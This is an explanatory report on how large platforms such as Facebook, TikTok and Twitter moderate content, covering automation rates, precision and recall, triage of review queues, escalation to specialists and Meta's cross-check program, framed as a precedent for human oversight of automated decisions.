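# Content moderation at scale as a precedent for human oversight of automated decisions

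## How platforms moderate and what people still review

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online platform against the platform's rules and the law, and acting on what breaks them. A platform can delete a post, show it to fewer people, stop it earning money or close the account behind it. On some sites, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, volunteers do much of this by hand. On the largest commercial platforms, most of it happens through automated decisions, which a machine makes and carries out without a person judging the case first.

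Platforms make too many moderation decisions for people to review each one. As the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains, the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to give users a "statement of reasons" whenever they remove or restrict a post, and a public database collects these statements. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million statements from eight platforms for July to December 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. *Trading nuance for scale*, an analysis of 439 million statements, found that platforms enforced the vast majority of their decisions automatically. Platforms therefore face, on a large scale, the question of what human oversight can achieve when no person sees most of the decisions. The same question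 now arises with AI systems that act on their own.

### One post through the pipeline

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes the platform's moderation process in some detail. In a hypothetical case, someone in Germany writes "I'm going to kill you" under a friend's holiday photo.

Facebook first applies rate limits, which cap how quickly an account can post, because bots post faster than people do. Matching software then compares the comment with text, images, links and videos that Meta has already found to break its rules. Exact or near copies typically come down at once. This comment matches nothing, so it goes to a classifier, a model that scores how likely an item is to break a rule. The operator chooses thresholds, the scores above which the system acts alone or sends an item to a person. Say the comment scores 0.7 for incitement to violence,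 and the operator has set automatic removal at 0.95 and human review at 0.6 (again, invented numbers). The comment then joins a review queue, the ordered list of items waiting for a human reviewer.

Meta orders its review queues by severity, by how fast an item is spreading and by how likely it is to break a rule, so a joke between friends may wait behind a suicide threat that thousands of people are sharing. If a reviewer removes an item, they mark which policy it broke, and Meta uses these labels to train the classifier further. The author can appeal the removal to Meta, and a user who reported a comment can appeal if Meta left it up. If Meta stands by its decision, the case may go on to the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation, or to an outside dispute settlement body under the DSA. Meta also regularly re-reviews random samples of decisions by both its algorithms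 and its reviewers, so it may re-examine the same decision much later.

Platforms remove many posts without human review, and the share varies widely by rule. Facebook removed 23.8 million items of ordinary user content in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81% of them by automation. The share was 99% for spam, 94% for adult nudity, 49% for hateful conduct, 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement. Spam made up almost half of all removals, and without it the overall share drops to 66%. The overall automation rate is therefore a poor guide to how platforms handle decisions that depend on context. *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams*, a guide from the field's professional association, TSPA, gives the usual explanation that AI may be good at detecting nudity, while some kinds of hate speech are harder to act on automatically.

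### Precision, recall and prevalence

Prevalence is the share of all content, or of all views, that breaks the rules. Precision is the share of the system's removals that were correct under the rules. Recall is the share of all rule-breaking items that the system removed. The counts below are for a million hypothetical posts, with precision and recall set close to the 96% and 52% that Facebook reported to the EU for its automated moderation in late 2025.

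| | Breaks the rules | Within the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 520 | 22 | 542 |
| Left up | 480 | 998,978 | 999,458 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence here is 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%, which is a realistic order of magnitude. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives 0.07 to 0.08% for adult nudity on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and 0.20 to 0.21% for violent and graphic content. Precision is 520 out of 542, or 96%. Recall is 520 out of 1,000, or 52%.

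Platforms also publish accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right. Accuracy is not very informative when prevalence is low. In the table it is 99.95%, but a system that removed nothing would score 99.9%. Facebook, for example, reported an accuracy of 1.0000 with a recall of 0.52.

Changing the removal threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A lower threshold would catch some of the 480 missed posts but would also take down more harmless ones. Harmless posts are so numerous that even a tiny error rate among them produces many wrong removals. If the system wrongly removed one harmless post in a thousand, it would make 999 wrong removals, and precision would fall to 34% even with recall unchanged.

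Public claims about error rates also depend on the denominator. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Meta has also published a global enforcement precision of around 91% on Facebook for the first half of 2026, which means that about one removal in eleven was a mistake. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of everything posted and the second is based only on removals. In the table, the 22 wrong removals are 4% of removals and 0.002% of posts.

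An operator can estimate precision by having people recheck a sample of removals. Recall is far harder to estimate, because the 480 misses are scattered among 999,458 posts that stayed up, roughly one in every 2,000. Judging by the recall figures that platforms gave the EU for late 2025, several of them seem to have no settled way of measuring it. Trujillo and colleagues list a recall of 0.0015 for YouTube's user content and 0.9996 for its advertisements. TikTok reported a recall of 0.938, and it also gave 93.8% as the share of violating content that automation handled without human review. TikTok may have entered one quantity in place of the other, but they are different, since the second leaves out every violation that TikTok missed.

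### Deciding, intervening, measuring

People do three different jobs in this system. The most familiar is deciding individual cases. A reviewer takes an item from the queue and decides it, so there is no automated decision to oversee. When a user reports a Facebook post as illegal under the DSA, for example, Meta has a person review the notice, although repeat notices get the same answer as the first. Platforms often hire outside firms for most case review and keep their own employees for high-risk investigations. They can review more cases only if they add reviewers or the reviewers read faster.

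Intervening in a running system is a different job from reviewing posts, and the people who do it may read very few of them. Meta's staff track how many items each automated tool acts on, how many users appeal, and how many appeals succeed. If those numbers look abnormal, engineers may recheck an entry in the matching list, send a sample of a classifier's recent results to human reviewers, or retire a classifier that has clearly broken. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrong removals on Meta's platforms for a very brief period. Someone watching the totals can notice and stop this kind of failure, but a reviewer working through a queue might never notice it.

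People also measure and correct the system as a whole. Before Meta fully launches a new classifier, it runs the model in a mode that only logs what it would have done, and reviewers check the results against current posts. After launch, Meta conducts random audits and uses the findings in retraining. This work also depends on human judgment, which sometimes complicates it. Measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflows that affected how reviewers labeled the samples.

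The interdisciplinary framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. In real-time oversight, a person stops, changes or overrides individual outputs before harm occurs. Systemic oversight often uses aggregate data over days or weeks and aims to prevent future harm, for example by retraining a model. The framework also includes a compliance layer, in which someone enforces legal and contractual duties. Moderation fits this framework imperfectly because an automated removal takes effect before anyone can override it. Intervention therefore mostly means preventing further wrong removals, and users whose content has already been wrongly removed have to appeal.

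### Current volumes and staff

According to figures Social Media Today published from TikTok's DSA report, TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU between July and December 2025, and its automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review. TikTok said 97.6% of the automated decisions were correct. The removal total includes comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, so it can't be compared with earlier totals. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million items, and the automated share was 94.1%. Social Media Today reported that TikTok then had 3,738 moderators for 189 million monthly users in the EU, down from 6,354 moderators in October 2024. It also reported that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 in the company's March 2026 report to about 5,900 in the next one. Meta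 plans to replace some reviewers with AI.

By rough arithmetic, the shortage of moderators is most severe for content that stays up. If TikTok's 3,738 moderators had spent those six months only rechecking the 98 million or so automated removals, each would have had about 26,000 to check, or some 210 per working day, with a little over two minutes for each. That would be grueling and leave nobody for the queue, but it is conceivable. Far more content stays up. Worldwide, TikTok removed 175 million videos in the last three months of 2025, about 0.5% of what users uploaded, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That implies around 35 billion uploads in the quarter, more than any plausible workforce could watch.

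Total headcounts also don't show how unevenly reviewers are spread across languages. Meta's breakdown by language for the first half of 2025 listed roughly 7,900 reviewers for Facebook and Instagram. About 5,200 of them worked in Spanish or Portuguese, which Meta covers with global teams. There were three reviewers for Estonian, three for Latvian, one for Maltese and none for Irish. A further 4,600 people worldwide reviewed material such as nudity, for which language hardly matters, but threats and insults in Maltese apparently had only one human reviewer.

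All these numbers come from the companies, and they are sometimes inconsistent. Trujillo and colleagues compared the platforms' summary reports with their entries in the EU database and found that Facebook and Instagram claimed extensive automation in the reports but marked none of their database entries as fully automated. X labeled nearly all of its entries as free of automation, even though it made the decisions almost instantly after the content was posted. TikTok's report listed 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its own terms, while its database entries showed 169 million. On 2 December 2026 the Commission brought platforms and national regulators together to discuss such inconsistencies, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*. The data are reliable enough to show that enforcement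 is mostly automated, but not to support comparisons between platforms that differ by a few percentage points.

### Why the law relies on people

Lawmakers still call for human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it for AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. As Gaube and colleagues present the reasoning, technical safeguards leave some risks, and a person may catch what they miss: wrong outputs, malfunctions, deliberate manipulation, and unjust results from software that worked as intended. People in many fields now see the human overseer as perhaps the last safeguard.

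The DSA requires less. *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* states that the law allows automated moderation and sets no specific rules on how many resources a platform must devote to it. Platforms have to be open about their use of automation and its accuracy, and qualified staff should ensure fair decisions when users complain. The human safeguard thus comes mainly at the appeal stage, after the automated system has acted and only if someone objects.

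Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They say an overseer needs enough understanding to recognize when to act and enough control to do it. An organization that puts a person in the process without these can create an illusion of human control, in which the person carries the responsibility but lacks the power to prevent the harm. A reviewer may also formally approve a decision without checking it, which this report calls nominal review. Reviewers can check only the decisions that reach them, and with a few thousand reviewers for millions of decisions a day, somebody has to choose which ones do.

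## Choosing which machine decisions a person sees

Triage means choosing which items people review, and in what order, when they cannot review them all. Early on, Facebook's reviewers mostly worked through posts that users had reported. Meta now says that under this method reviewers often spent too much time on mild or plainly harmless posts, and that many of their decisions were of little use for training its classifiers. By August 2020, software ranked posts for reviewers instead of presenting reports in the order they arrived, according to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020).

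### Two thresholds and a ranking

Triage starts with the two thresholds from the Facebook example. Reviewers see only the posts that score between them, because a reviewer is most useful where the machine's score leaves the most doubt. Suppose each score is an accurate probability that a post breaks the rules. Out of 100 posts scored 0.97, about 97 break the rules, so a perfect reviewer who read them all would reverse only about three removals. Out of 100 posts scored 0.5, the machine would get about 50 wrong whether it removed them all or left them all up, and the reviewer could correct every mistake.

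*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) summarizes two papers on how Meta chooses which posts its reviewers see. Several models score each post, and the system puts their scores on a common scale and takes the highest. A post can also enter a queue because a user reported it or because it is connected to an item already under review. Reviewers also see some posts that a classifier has already removed, if the score was below a threshold that staff set by hand. When a reviewer is free, the system picks a queue that suits their language and skills and gives them the top item. Meta can reserve a percentage of reviewing time for the less urgent queues so that they don't stop completely.

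One formula from Meta ranks posts by both severity and reach. It multiplies a post's estimated severity by its predicted future views plus a constant, which presumably keeps posts with tiny audiences from scoring zero. Leaving out the constant, a post with a 90% chance of breaking a mild rule and 100 predicted views would score 90. A post with a 20% chance of breaking a rule ten times as serious and 50,000 predicted views would score 100,000. A queue sorted by probability alone would put the first post ahead of the second.

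Future views are hard to predict. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) describes three rules that platforms use to rank posts for human review. The first uses only the probability of a violation, regardless of how many people see the post. The second multiplies that probability by the post's recent views, but doesn't account for future views. The third multiplies it by the predicted remaining views, and can fill the top of the queue with posts that might go viral but probably break no rule.

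Ranking posts by even a good forecast ignores the option of waiting to see what happens. In an example from the same paper, one text post and one video arrive in each period, and a reviewer can check one post per period. A text post does 2 units of harm per period for five periods. A video does 3 units in its first period and then, with equal probability, either does no more harm or goes viral and does 6 units in each of the next four. A new video therefore does more harm than a new text post in its first period (3 units against 2) and more expected harm in total (15 against 10). Under both view-based rules, the reviewer would always check the new video and never a text post. Average harm would be 10 units per period, and half the reviews would go to videos that would have done no harm after their first period. If the reviewer instead leaves each video for one period, checks only those that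 went viral and spends the remaining time on new text posts, average harm falls to 8 units per period.

Gocmen and colleagues turn this into a score by capping the predicted remaining views, so that a small chance of an enormous audience cannot dominate the ranking. They tested the score in simulations that combined real view histories of YouTube videos with synthetic violation probabilities. Using the score prevented as many rule-breaking views as the existing rules did, with 11 to 20% fewer reviewer hours, though a live system might not achieve the same savings. Two of the four authors work at Meta.

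### How many errors remain

Imagine a platform that makes 10 million automated decisions a day about whether to remove posts. If 2% are wrong, that is 200,000 errors. Reviewers can check 8% of the decisions, or 800,000, and they are right 80% of the time, whether or not the machine was right. If the platform picks the 800,000 at random, 2% of them will be errors. Suppose a good ranking instead puts half of all the errors among the 800,000 reviewed.

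| | Random selection | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the reviewed decisions | 16,000 | 100,000 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 12,800 | 80,000 |
| Original errors left | 187,200 | 120,000 |
| Correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn | 156,800 | 140,000 |
| Wrong decisions at the end of the day | 344,000 | 260,000 |

With ranking, the same reviewers correct more than six times as many errors. Of the 120,000 that remain, reviewers saw and missed 20,000, and nobody looked at the other 100,000.

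In the bottom rows, where reviewers are wrong 20% of the time, the platform ends the day with more wrong decisions than the 200,000 it would have had without review. These reviewers also overturn correct decisions, which make up most of the queue even after ranking, so the new errors outnumber the corrections. To break even, reviewers would have to overturn fewer than about 11% of the correct decisions in the ranked queue, or 1.6% in the random one. Requiring a second, independent reviewer to agree before a decision is overturned would reduce wrong decisions for the ranked queue to 164,000, but it would take 220,000 extra reviews. The example may be too pessimistic because reviewers probably do better than 80% on clear cases, although the two thresholds are meant to send them the unclear ones.

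### When more arrives than people can review

Now suppose that 840,000 items a day enter the queue, 5% more than the reviewers can handle. The backlog grows by 40,000 items a day. After 30 days it reaches 1.2 million, or a day and a half of work for the whole staff, and after a year it reaches 14.6 million, or more than 18 days of work. Cutting arrivals to 800,000 a day would stop the growth but leave the existing backlog. To clear the first month's backlog during the second month, with arrivals unchanged, the platform would have to review 880,000 items a day, 10% more than it can now.

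If reviewers take the oldest item first, every item waits equally long, and most of a post's audience may have already seen it by the time a reviewer opens it. If they work by rank, they review the top items promptly but never reach the bottom 40,000 or so each day, about one in 21, which is effectively a decision to leave those items as they are.

How much damage a delay in review does depends on what happens to a post while it waits. Under Meta's cross-check program, posts by listed users stay up while staff give them extra review, even after Meta has identified them as breaking its rules. The Oversight Board found that the program had a backlog because more posts could come in than Meta could review. Decisions took more than five days on average, and the posts stayed up while they were spreading fastest.

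Meta has another queue for suspected wrongful removals, where posts stay down while they wait for review. The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) concerns an Urdu-language newspaper in India that posted on Facebook that a Taliban spokesman had announced the reopening of schools for girls. A reviewer removed the post as praise for a terrorist organization, and a second reviewer agreed on appeal, although Meta's rules allow reporting on such groups. The post then entered the queue, which Meta ranks by the probability of a mistake, the expected reach, and the sensitivity of the topic and the account. Fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers worked on the queue, and they had other duties. The post never ranked high enough for them to see it, and Meta restored it only after the Board took up the case. The Board thought that a news outlet's report on a matter of public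 interest should have scored higher, so both the ranking and the staffing seem to have failed.

### A test on one day of Twitter

Outsiders can rarely test triage on real posts because platforms don't share the necessary data. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) did so in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, using all public tweets from 24 hours in September 2022, about a month before Elon Musk bought Twitter. They sampled 540,000 tweets from eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labeled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy at the time. On average across the languages, only 0.29% of tweets were hateful, but that still came to about 225,000 a day.

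Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The 20% that had disappeared probably overstates Twitter's enforcement, because some users delete their own tweets and the data don't distinguish those deletions from Twitter's. Account suspensions, which were certainly Twitter's decisions, accounted for 8.6%. With other characteristics held constant, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely, while the difference for hate was too small to distinguish from zero. Hateful tweets that called for violence or drew more early engagement were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets. The results therefore show no sign that Twitter ranked hate by severity or reach, although the samples were too small to detect modest differences.

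Tonneau and colleagues then tested whether classifiers could do the job without human reviewers. They tried popular open models for each language, the commercial service Perspective API, and OpenAI's large language model GPT-5.1. None combined high precision with high recall in any language. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, 38% were rude or profane but did not attack a protected group. Other false alarms quoted hateful language without endorsing it.

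The same classifiers were good at ranking, though. About half of all hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. By rough arithmetic, a million tweets contain about 2,900 hateful ones, and about 1,450 of those are among the 32,000 tweets with the highest scores. A system that removed all 32,000 would be wrong more than 95% of the time, but a reviewer who read them would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in about 345 when reading at random.

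Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators working from such a ranking. They ranked tweets by hate score multiplied by the logarithm of one plus engagement (likes, replies, retweets and quotes) in the first ten minutes, and the simulated moderators worked down the list. Three moderators had to read every tweet, and each read 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, so three moderators got through 800 tweets a day. The researchers took staffing figures from the company's 2023 report to the EU and assigned 31% of those moderators to hate speech. This simulated workforce prevented 24.5% of exposure to hate, as measured by early engagement and averaged over the six languages with published staffing. Exposure fell meaningfully in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

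Preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages would take 21,665 moderators and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or about $400 million a year. English alone would cost 1.3% of revenue, and German about $21 million. With one reader per tweet instead of three, the cost for all eight languages falls to 2.6%. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists more because of how platforms allocate resources than because of technical limits. They compare the costs with the maximum fines for failing to act, which reach 10% of turnover under the UK's Online Safety Act. The comparison is convincing for English and German but weaker for all eight languages together, because 7.9% is not significantly below 10% and is above the DSA's maximum of 6%.

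Ranking by reach keeps these costs down. Showing reviewers 80% of hateful tweets, regardless of audience, would cost 16.6% of revenue. But 11% of the hateful tweets drew 80% of the engagement, while two-thirds drew none in the first ten minutes. Because the logarithm of one is zero, those two-thirds score zero and rank last, however hateful they are. That makes sense if the aim is to reduce total exposure, but abuse directed at one person can do serious harm without an audience.

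The simulation also favors triage because it ranks tweets by the same ten minutes of engagement that it then counts as prevented, which amounts to assuming that early engagement perfectly predicts the rest. It assumes that reviews are quick and correct, and it counts only wages as costs, but its three readers per tweet are probably more than platforms use. The data cover text from a single day, on a platform that has since changed its owner, rules and staff. GPT-5.1 was the newest model tested, and it gave only yes-or-no answers, so the results don't show how well it would rank tweets. Stronger models have come out since, and Meta makes large claims for its own. But better models may not remove the need for judgment, since even the trained annotators agreed only moderately about which tweets were hateful.

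### Letting the queue set the threshold

Tonneau and colleagues simulated a fixed staff and a single day's posts. On a working platform, the number of posts and the number of reviewers on duty both vary, and thresholds that suit a quiet afternoon may overload the queue during a crisis. Lykouris and Weng treat this as a problem in "learning to defer", the study of when a machine should hand a decision to a person. Earlier work often assigned a fixed penalty to each handover. Lykouris and Weng instead penalize congestion, because each post that joins the queue makes others wait.

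The model sorts posts into types, where a type stands for everything the classifier can detect about a post. Each post also has a true harm per period, positive if it should come down and negative if it should stay up, which only a reviewer can discover. In the simplest version, the system has reliable statistics on how harm varies within each type. It first makes whichever choice, keep or remove, has the lower expected loss. Call the loss that remains *r* per period, and call the number of periods in which people view the post *ℓ*. Without a review, the expected loss from the post is *r* × *ℓ*. The system sends the post to a reviewer if

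*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*

where *Q* is the number of posts of that type already waiting and *β* is a constant that sets how long a queue the operator will tolerate.

In the paper's example, text posts are harmful half the time and videos 95% of the time, with a harm of plus or minus 1 per period. Any guess about a text post is wrong half the time, so *r* is 0.5. The best guess about a video is to remove it, which is wrong 5% of the time, so *r* is 0.05. In one of the paper's simulations, people view text posts for 10,000 periods and videos for 1,000, and *β* is about 0.007. The system then admits a text post to the review queue if no more than 35 others are waiting, and a video only if no other video is waiting. The standard for getting a review rises as the queue gets longer.

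Fixed thresholds cannot adjust in this way. They also usually depend on the average harm of a type of post, which is a poor guide to the value of a review. Posts of one type may all be close to the borderline, so the decision on each hardly matters. Another type may look safe on average but include a few very harmful posts, and reviewers' time is better spent there.

When a reviewer comes free, the system picks the type of post with the longest queue, giving more weight to types that reviewers get through quickly, and hands over the oldest post of that type.

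Lykouris and Weng compare this rule with two extremes. Suppose one post arrives in every period and reviewers finish one every two periods on average. The best possible plan reviews half the posts. A platform that reviews none loses twice as much as that plan. A platform that queues every post loses at least a third more than the best plan, because the queue grows without limit and soon almost every post has stopped circulating before a reviewer opens it. Under both policies, the excess loss grows in proportion to how long posts circulate, as it does in the worst case under any fixed threshold. Under the queue-sensitive rule, the excess loss grows only with the square root of that time, so quadrupling the lifetime of posts doubles it. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no deterministic rule based on queue length can beat that rate.

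The model assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If reviewers are right 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, and the machine judges 95% of videos correctly, sending those videos to reviewers would make the decisions worse. A platform therefore needs to know how accurate its reviewers are on each type of post, as well as how long the queue is.

### Errors that never reach the queue

The rule also depends on knowing how harmful each type of post is, and the system learns this only from posts that people have reviewed. A common solution is to treat reviews of unfamiliar types as valuable until the data show otherwise. Lykouris and Weng prove that this can fail badly. In their example, text posts arrive first and fill the queue. Videos come later, but the text queue always stays longer, so reviewers almost certainly never get to a video. Without labels, the system keeps estimating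 the videos' average harm at zero and leaves them all up, although 95% are harmful. Their remedy is to reserve one place at the front of the queue for a post whose type the system cannot yet classify reliably.

This works when the statistics reveal the uncertainty, but not when a classifier gives a confident score that is wrong. Suppose drug dealers adopt an innocent phrase as a code word, and a classifier scores their posts at 0.02, like the ordinary conversations they resemble. The posts fall below the lower threshold, no reviewer labels them, and the next version of the classifier makes the same mistake. A news report full of a terrorist group's vocabulary might score 0.98 and be removed immediately. Meta does send some automated removals to reviewers, but it selects them partly for their lower scores, so reviewers are least likely to see the most confident ones.

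User reports only partly bypass the classifier. Meta says that its technology also handles reports and, where it can analyze the content, automatically decides whether to act. An error the classifier makes with high confidence may therefore remain uncorrected after a user reports it, without any person having looked at the content.

In the worked example, the 9.2 million decisions that nobody reviewed contained 100,000 errors, or about 1.1%. The platform could not estimate that rate from its review queue, where one decision in eight was wrong, because decisions were queued for being doubtful. For the same reason, retraining the classifier on the reviewers' labels would mostly improve it on doubtful cases. To find the errors the classifier made with high confidence, someone has to check a random sample of all decisions.

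## Escalation from front-line reviewers to specialists

Even when triage selects the right post for review, the reviewer may not know enough to judge it or may lack the authority to apply the relevant rule. Escalation means passing such a case to someone with more expertise, information or authority. Meta's system is unusually well documented because the Oversight Board has questioned the company about it for years and published many of the answers.

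### From the classifier to the Oversight Board

Meta described most of the tiers below to the Oversight Board for its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, and some details have changed since. The front-line review time is the pace that Tonneau and colleagues assumed for tweets in their simulation, and a long video would take longer.

| Who decides | Information | Time | Powers | What sends a case up |
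|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated system | The post, its score, matches with known items | Almost none | Remove, leave up or queue | A doubtful score, wide predicted reach or a listed account |
| Front-line reviewer, often at an outside firm | The post and Meta's general rules | About 36 seconds | Remove or leave up under those rules | An appeal, a listed account or an employee's request |
| Second front-line reviewer | The same, plus any explanation from the user | Similar | Confirm or reverse the first decision | A listed account, an employee's request or an appeal to the Board |
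| Regional specialist | Local language and context | Target of 12 to 120 hours | Clear a post, or remove it if the account is not listed | A violation by a listed account |
| Policy team | Translations, local background, advice from lawyers and other staff | Over five days on average, including earlier steps | Apply every rule and exception | Internal disagreement, or serious risk to Meta or the public |
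| Oversight Board | Meta's answers, outside experts, public comments | Usually months, or 30 days in urgent cases | Make a binding ruling on the post and recommend wider changes | |

Between the policy team and the Board, a few cases go to Meta's senior leadership, for example when a government might block the service.

In 2022, the people with the relevant expertise often lacked the authority to use it. Regional specialists knew the language but could not apply Meta's exceptions, which only the policy team could do, working from translations. After the Board objected, Meta promised to staff every cross-check decision with people who speak the language "wherever possible", but warned that this could sometimes slow decisions.

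Higher tiers also don't always correct the decisions of lower ones. *News Documentary on Child Abuse in Pakistan* (2024), a case summary from Columbia University's Global Freedom of Expression, describes one example. Over 18 months, 67 users reported the documentary, and Meta left it up after automated and human reviews. Separately, software that looks for posts likely to go viral flagged it, which sent it to Meta's own language and policy staff. The policy team removed it under the rules on child sexual exploitation and decided against an exception for newsworthy content. Most members of the Oversight Board later said Meta should have made that exception. By then the post had about 21.8 million views. The post went to specialists because of its predicted reach, but the final disagreement was about how to weigh public interest against harm, which more expertise would not necessarily have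 settled.

### Why some rules wait for escalation

Meta lets only specialized teams apply certain rules, because whether a post breaks them depends on facts outside the post. In 2022 these rules included a ban on violent threats against law enforcement officials. The same teams could leave up a post that broke a rule if the post was newsworthy or if removing it would defeat the rule's purpose.

Meta says it has not given such decisions to larger groups of reviewers because quality and consistency suffer. Thousands of people asked to guess what a speaker meant will guess differently. Meta therefore told the Oversight Board that it prefers reviewers not to infer intent, and that its rules on dangerous organizations call for removing a post by default when the user's intention is unclear. This makes decisions more consistent, but it can also lead reviewers to repeat the same mistake on speech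 whose meaning depends on context, such as news reports about terrorist groups.

According to the Oversight Board, cross-check sent about 0.01% of the content that Meta had identified for enforcement to specialists who could apply the contextual rules. Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so the specialists saw roughly 10,000 posts a day. Even at 99% accuracy, Meta would have made a million mistakes a day, and the specialists could have seen at most 1% of them. The Board called it misleading for Meta to say that the same policies apply to everyone, because most users' posts never reach anyone who can apply all of those policies.

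### A speech in the Pakistani parliament

On 16 May 2023, a small Urdu-language news outlet in Pakistan posted a ten-minute video on Facebook of a politician speaking in parliament. According to Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), he said conditions would not improve unless 50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges and 50 bureaucrats were hanged. He compared this to a supposed ancient Egyptian custom of sacrificing people to control the Nile's floods, and he counted himself among the guilty. Users shared the video about 20,000 times.

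According to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), Meta's automated systems flagged the video 45 times between June and September. Front-line reviewers handled two of those reports. One reviewer found no violation, and the other found that the video broke the rules on violence and incitement.

The automated systems brought the video to people's attention, but their 45 flags were hardly stronger evidence than one, since they all concerned the same video. The reviewers' disagreement was more informative because it suggested a hard case. However, the video went on to further review because the outlet was on Meta's cross-check list, not because the reviewers disagreed. The listing also kept the video up. Without it, the second reviewer's decision would presumably have taken the video down.

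Meta's policy and subject experts considered the whole video and its source. The caption described the strong reaction to the speech without endorsing it, and the outlet had no ties to the politician and no history of inciting violence. The experts concluded that the outlet was reporting the speech to inform people, which the rules allowed. Front-line reviewers' internal guidelines already included that exception, so the second reviewer could probably have reached the same result. The experts also decided that the politician was using heated rhetoric and not making a credible threat, a judgment Meta leaves to escalation teams.

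Meta then referred the case to the Board, which sent Meta 18 written questions and consulted experts on the language and politics of Pakistan. The experts said that Pakistani politicians often use provocative language to draw attention to an issue. The Board agreed with Meta and publicly explained how to tell such rhetoric from a threat. It noted that the politician named no specific targets, included himself and had no record of inciting violence. The Board also asked about the Pakistani government's requests to remove content, but Meta could not provide complete data in time.

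The Oversight Board ruled almost 11 months after the post and eight weeks after the election that made the speech so important. The delay did little harm because the video had stayed up throughout. By contrast, the Indian newspaper lost its post about the Taliban. Its page had once been on the cross-check list, but it lost that protection when Meta changed the system. The Board thought the post would probably not have been removed if the page had still been listed.

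### The cross-check list

Meta's cross-check program was meant to prevent the most consequential mistaken removals. In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported, using documents from former employee Frances Haugen, that the program exempted influential users from normal moderation. Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice.

By 2022 the program had two parts. The older one guaranteed extra review to accounts on a list. The list covered government figures, news organizations, businesses, celebrities and advertisers, as well as users whose posts Meta had often removed by mistake. The Oversight Board found that Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to deal with a mistake. Meta gave the highest sensitivity rating to errors that might reach the chief executive. It had no comprehensive way of deciding which journalists or human rights defenders to include on the list.

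The newer part used software to pick out likely mistakes from any user's posts, but reviewers checked these posts only in the time left over from the list. If nobody reviewed a post within two to four days, Meta applied the original decision. Reviewers found 70 to 80% of the posts they checked to be harmless, so many of the removals made without review were probably wrong.

A post from a listed account could go through five reviews, and any reviewer could end the process by clearing it. If each reviewer were independently wrong one time in five, a harmless post that a classifier flagged would have a 4% chance of coming down, because both the regional specialist and the policy team would have to get it wrong. A post that broke the rules would have a 36% chance of staying up, because either of them could clear it. Meta told the Board that it generally preferred to leave too much up in this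 program, because of "the perception of censorship".

The average cross-check decision took about 12 days for users in the United States and 17 for those in Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. In the best-known case, the soccer player Neymar reportedly posted intimate images of another person without consent. An internal review found that the video had 56 million views before Meta removed it, and Meta blamed a backlog for the delay. Meta gave the Board no evidence that cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. Extra review reversed between 30 and 90% of initial findings against listed accounts at different points in the year, so at times most of the posts left up during review did break the rules.

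The Board made 32 recommendations, including that Meta separate important public speech from business interests, hide severe violations while they waited for review and hire enough reviewers to avoid a backlog. In a March 2023 update to its *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), Meta accepted 11 in full and 15 in part, was still considering one and refused five. It agreed to clear the backlog and said it already removed some extremely severe posts while they awaited review. It refused to let users apply for a place on the list or to label listed accounts publicly, arguing that labels would make the accounts targets and encourage abuse of the system.

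Decisions have since become much faster. According to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, Meta reported that resolution time for 90% of the tasks in the cross-check queues fell by 96% between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. That would cut a five-day wait to about five hours. The figure excludes the other 10% of tasks, which may include the longest delays. Meta also changed how it builds and audits the list, and renamed the list-based part in 2024. Since 2026 it has reserved certain decisions for people. Faster review mainly reduces the harm from posts that stay up while they wait, and doesn't help users whose posts never reach the specialists.

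### Hard cases that stay at the bottom

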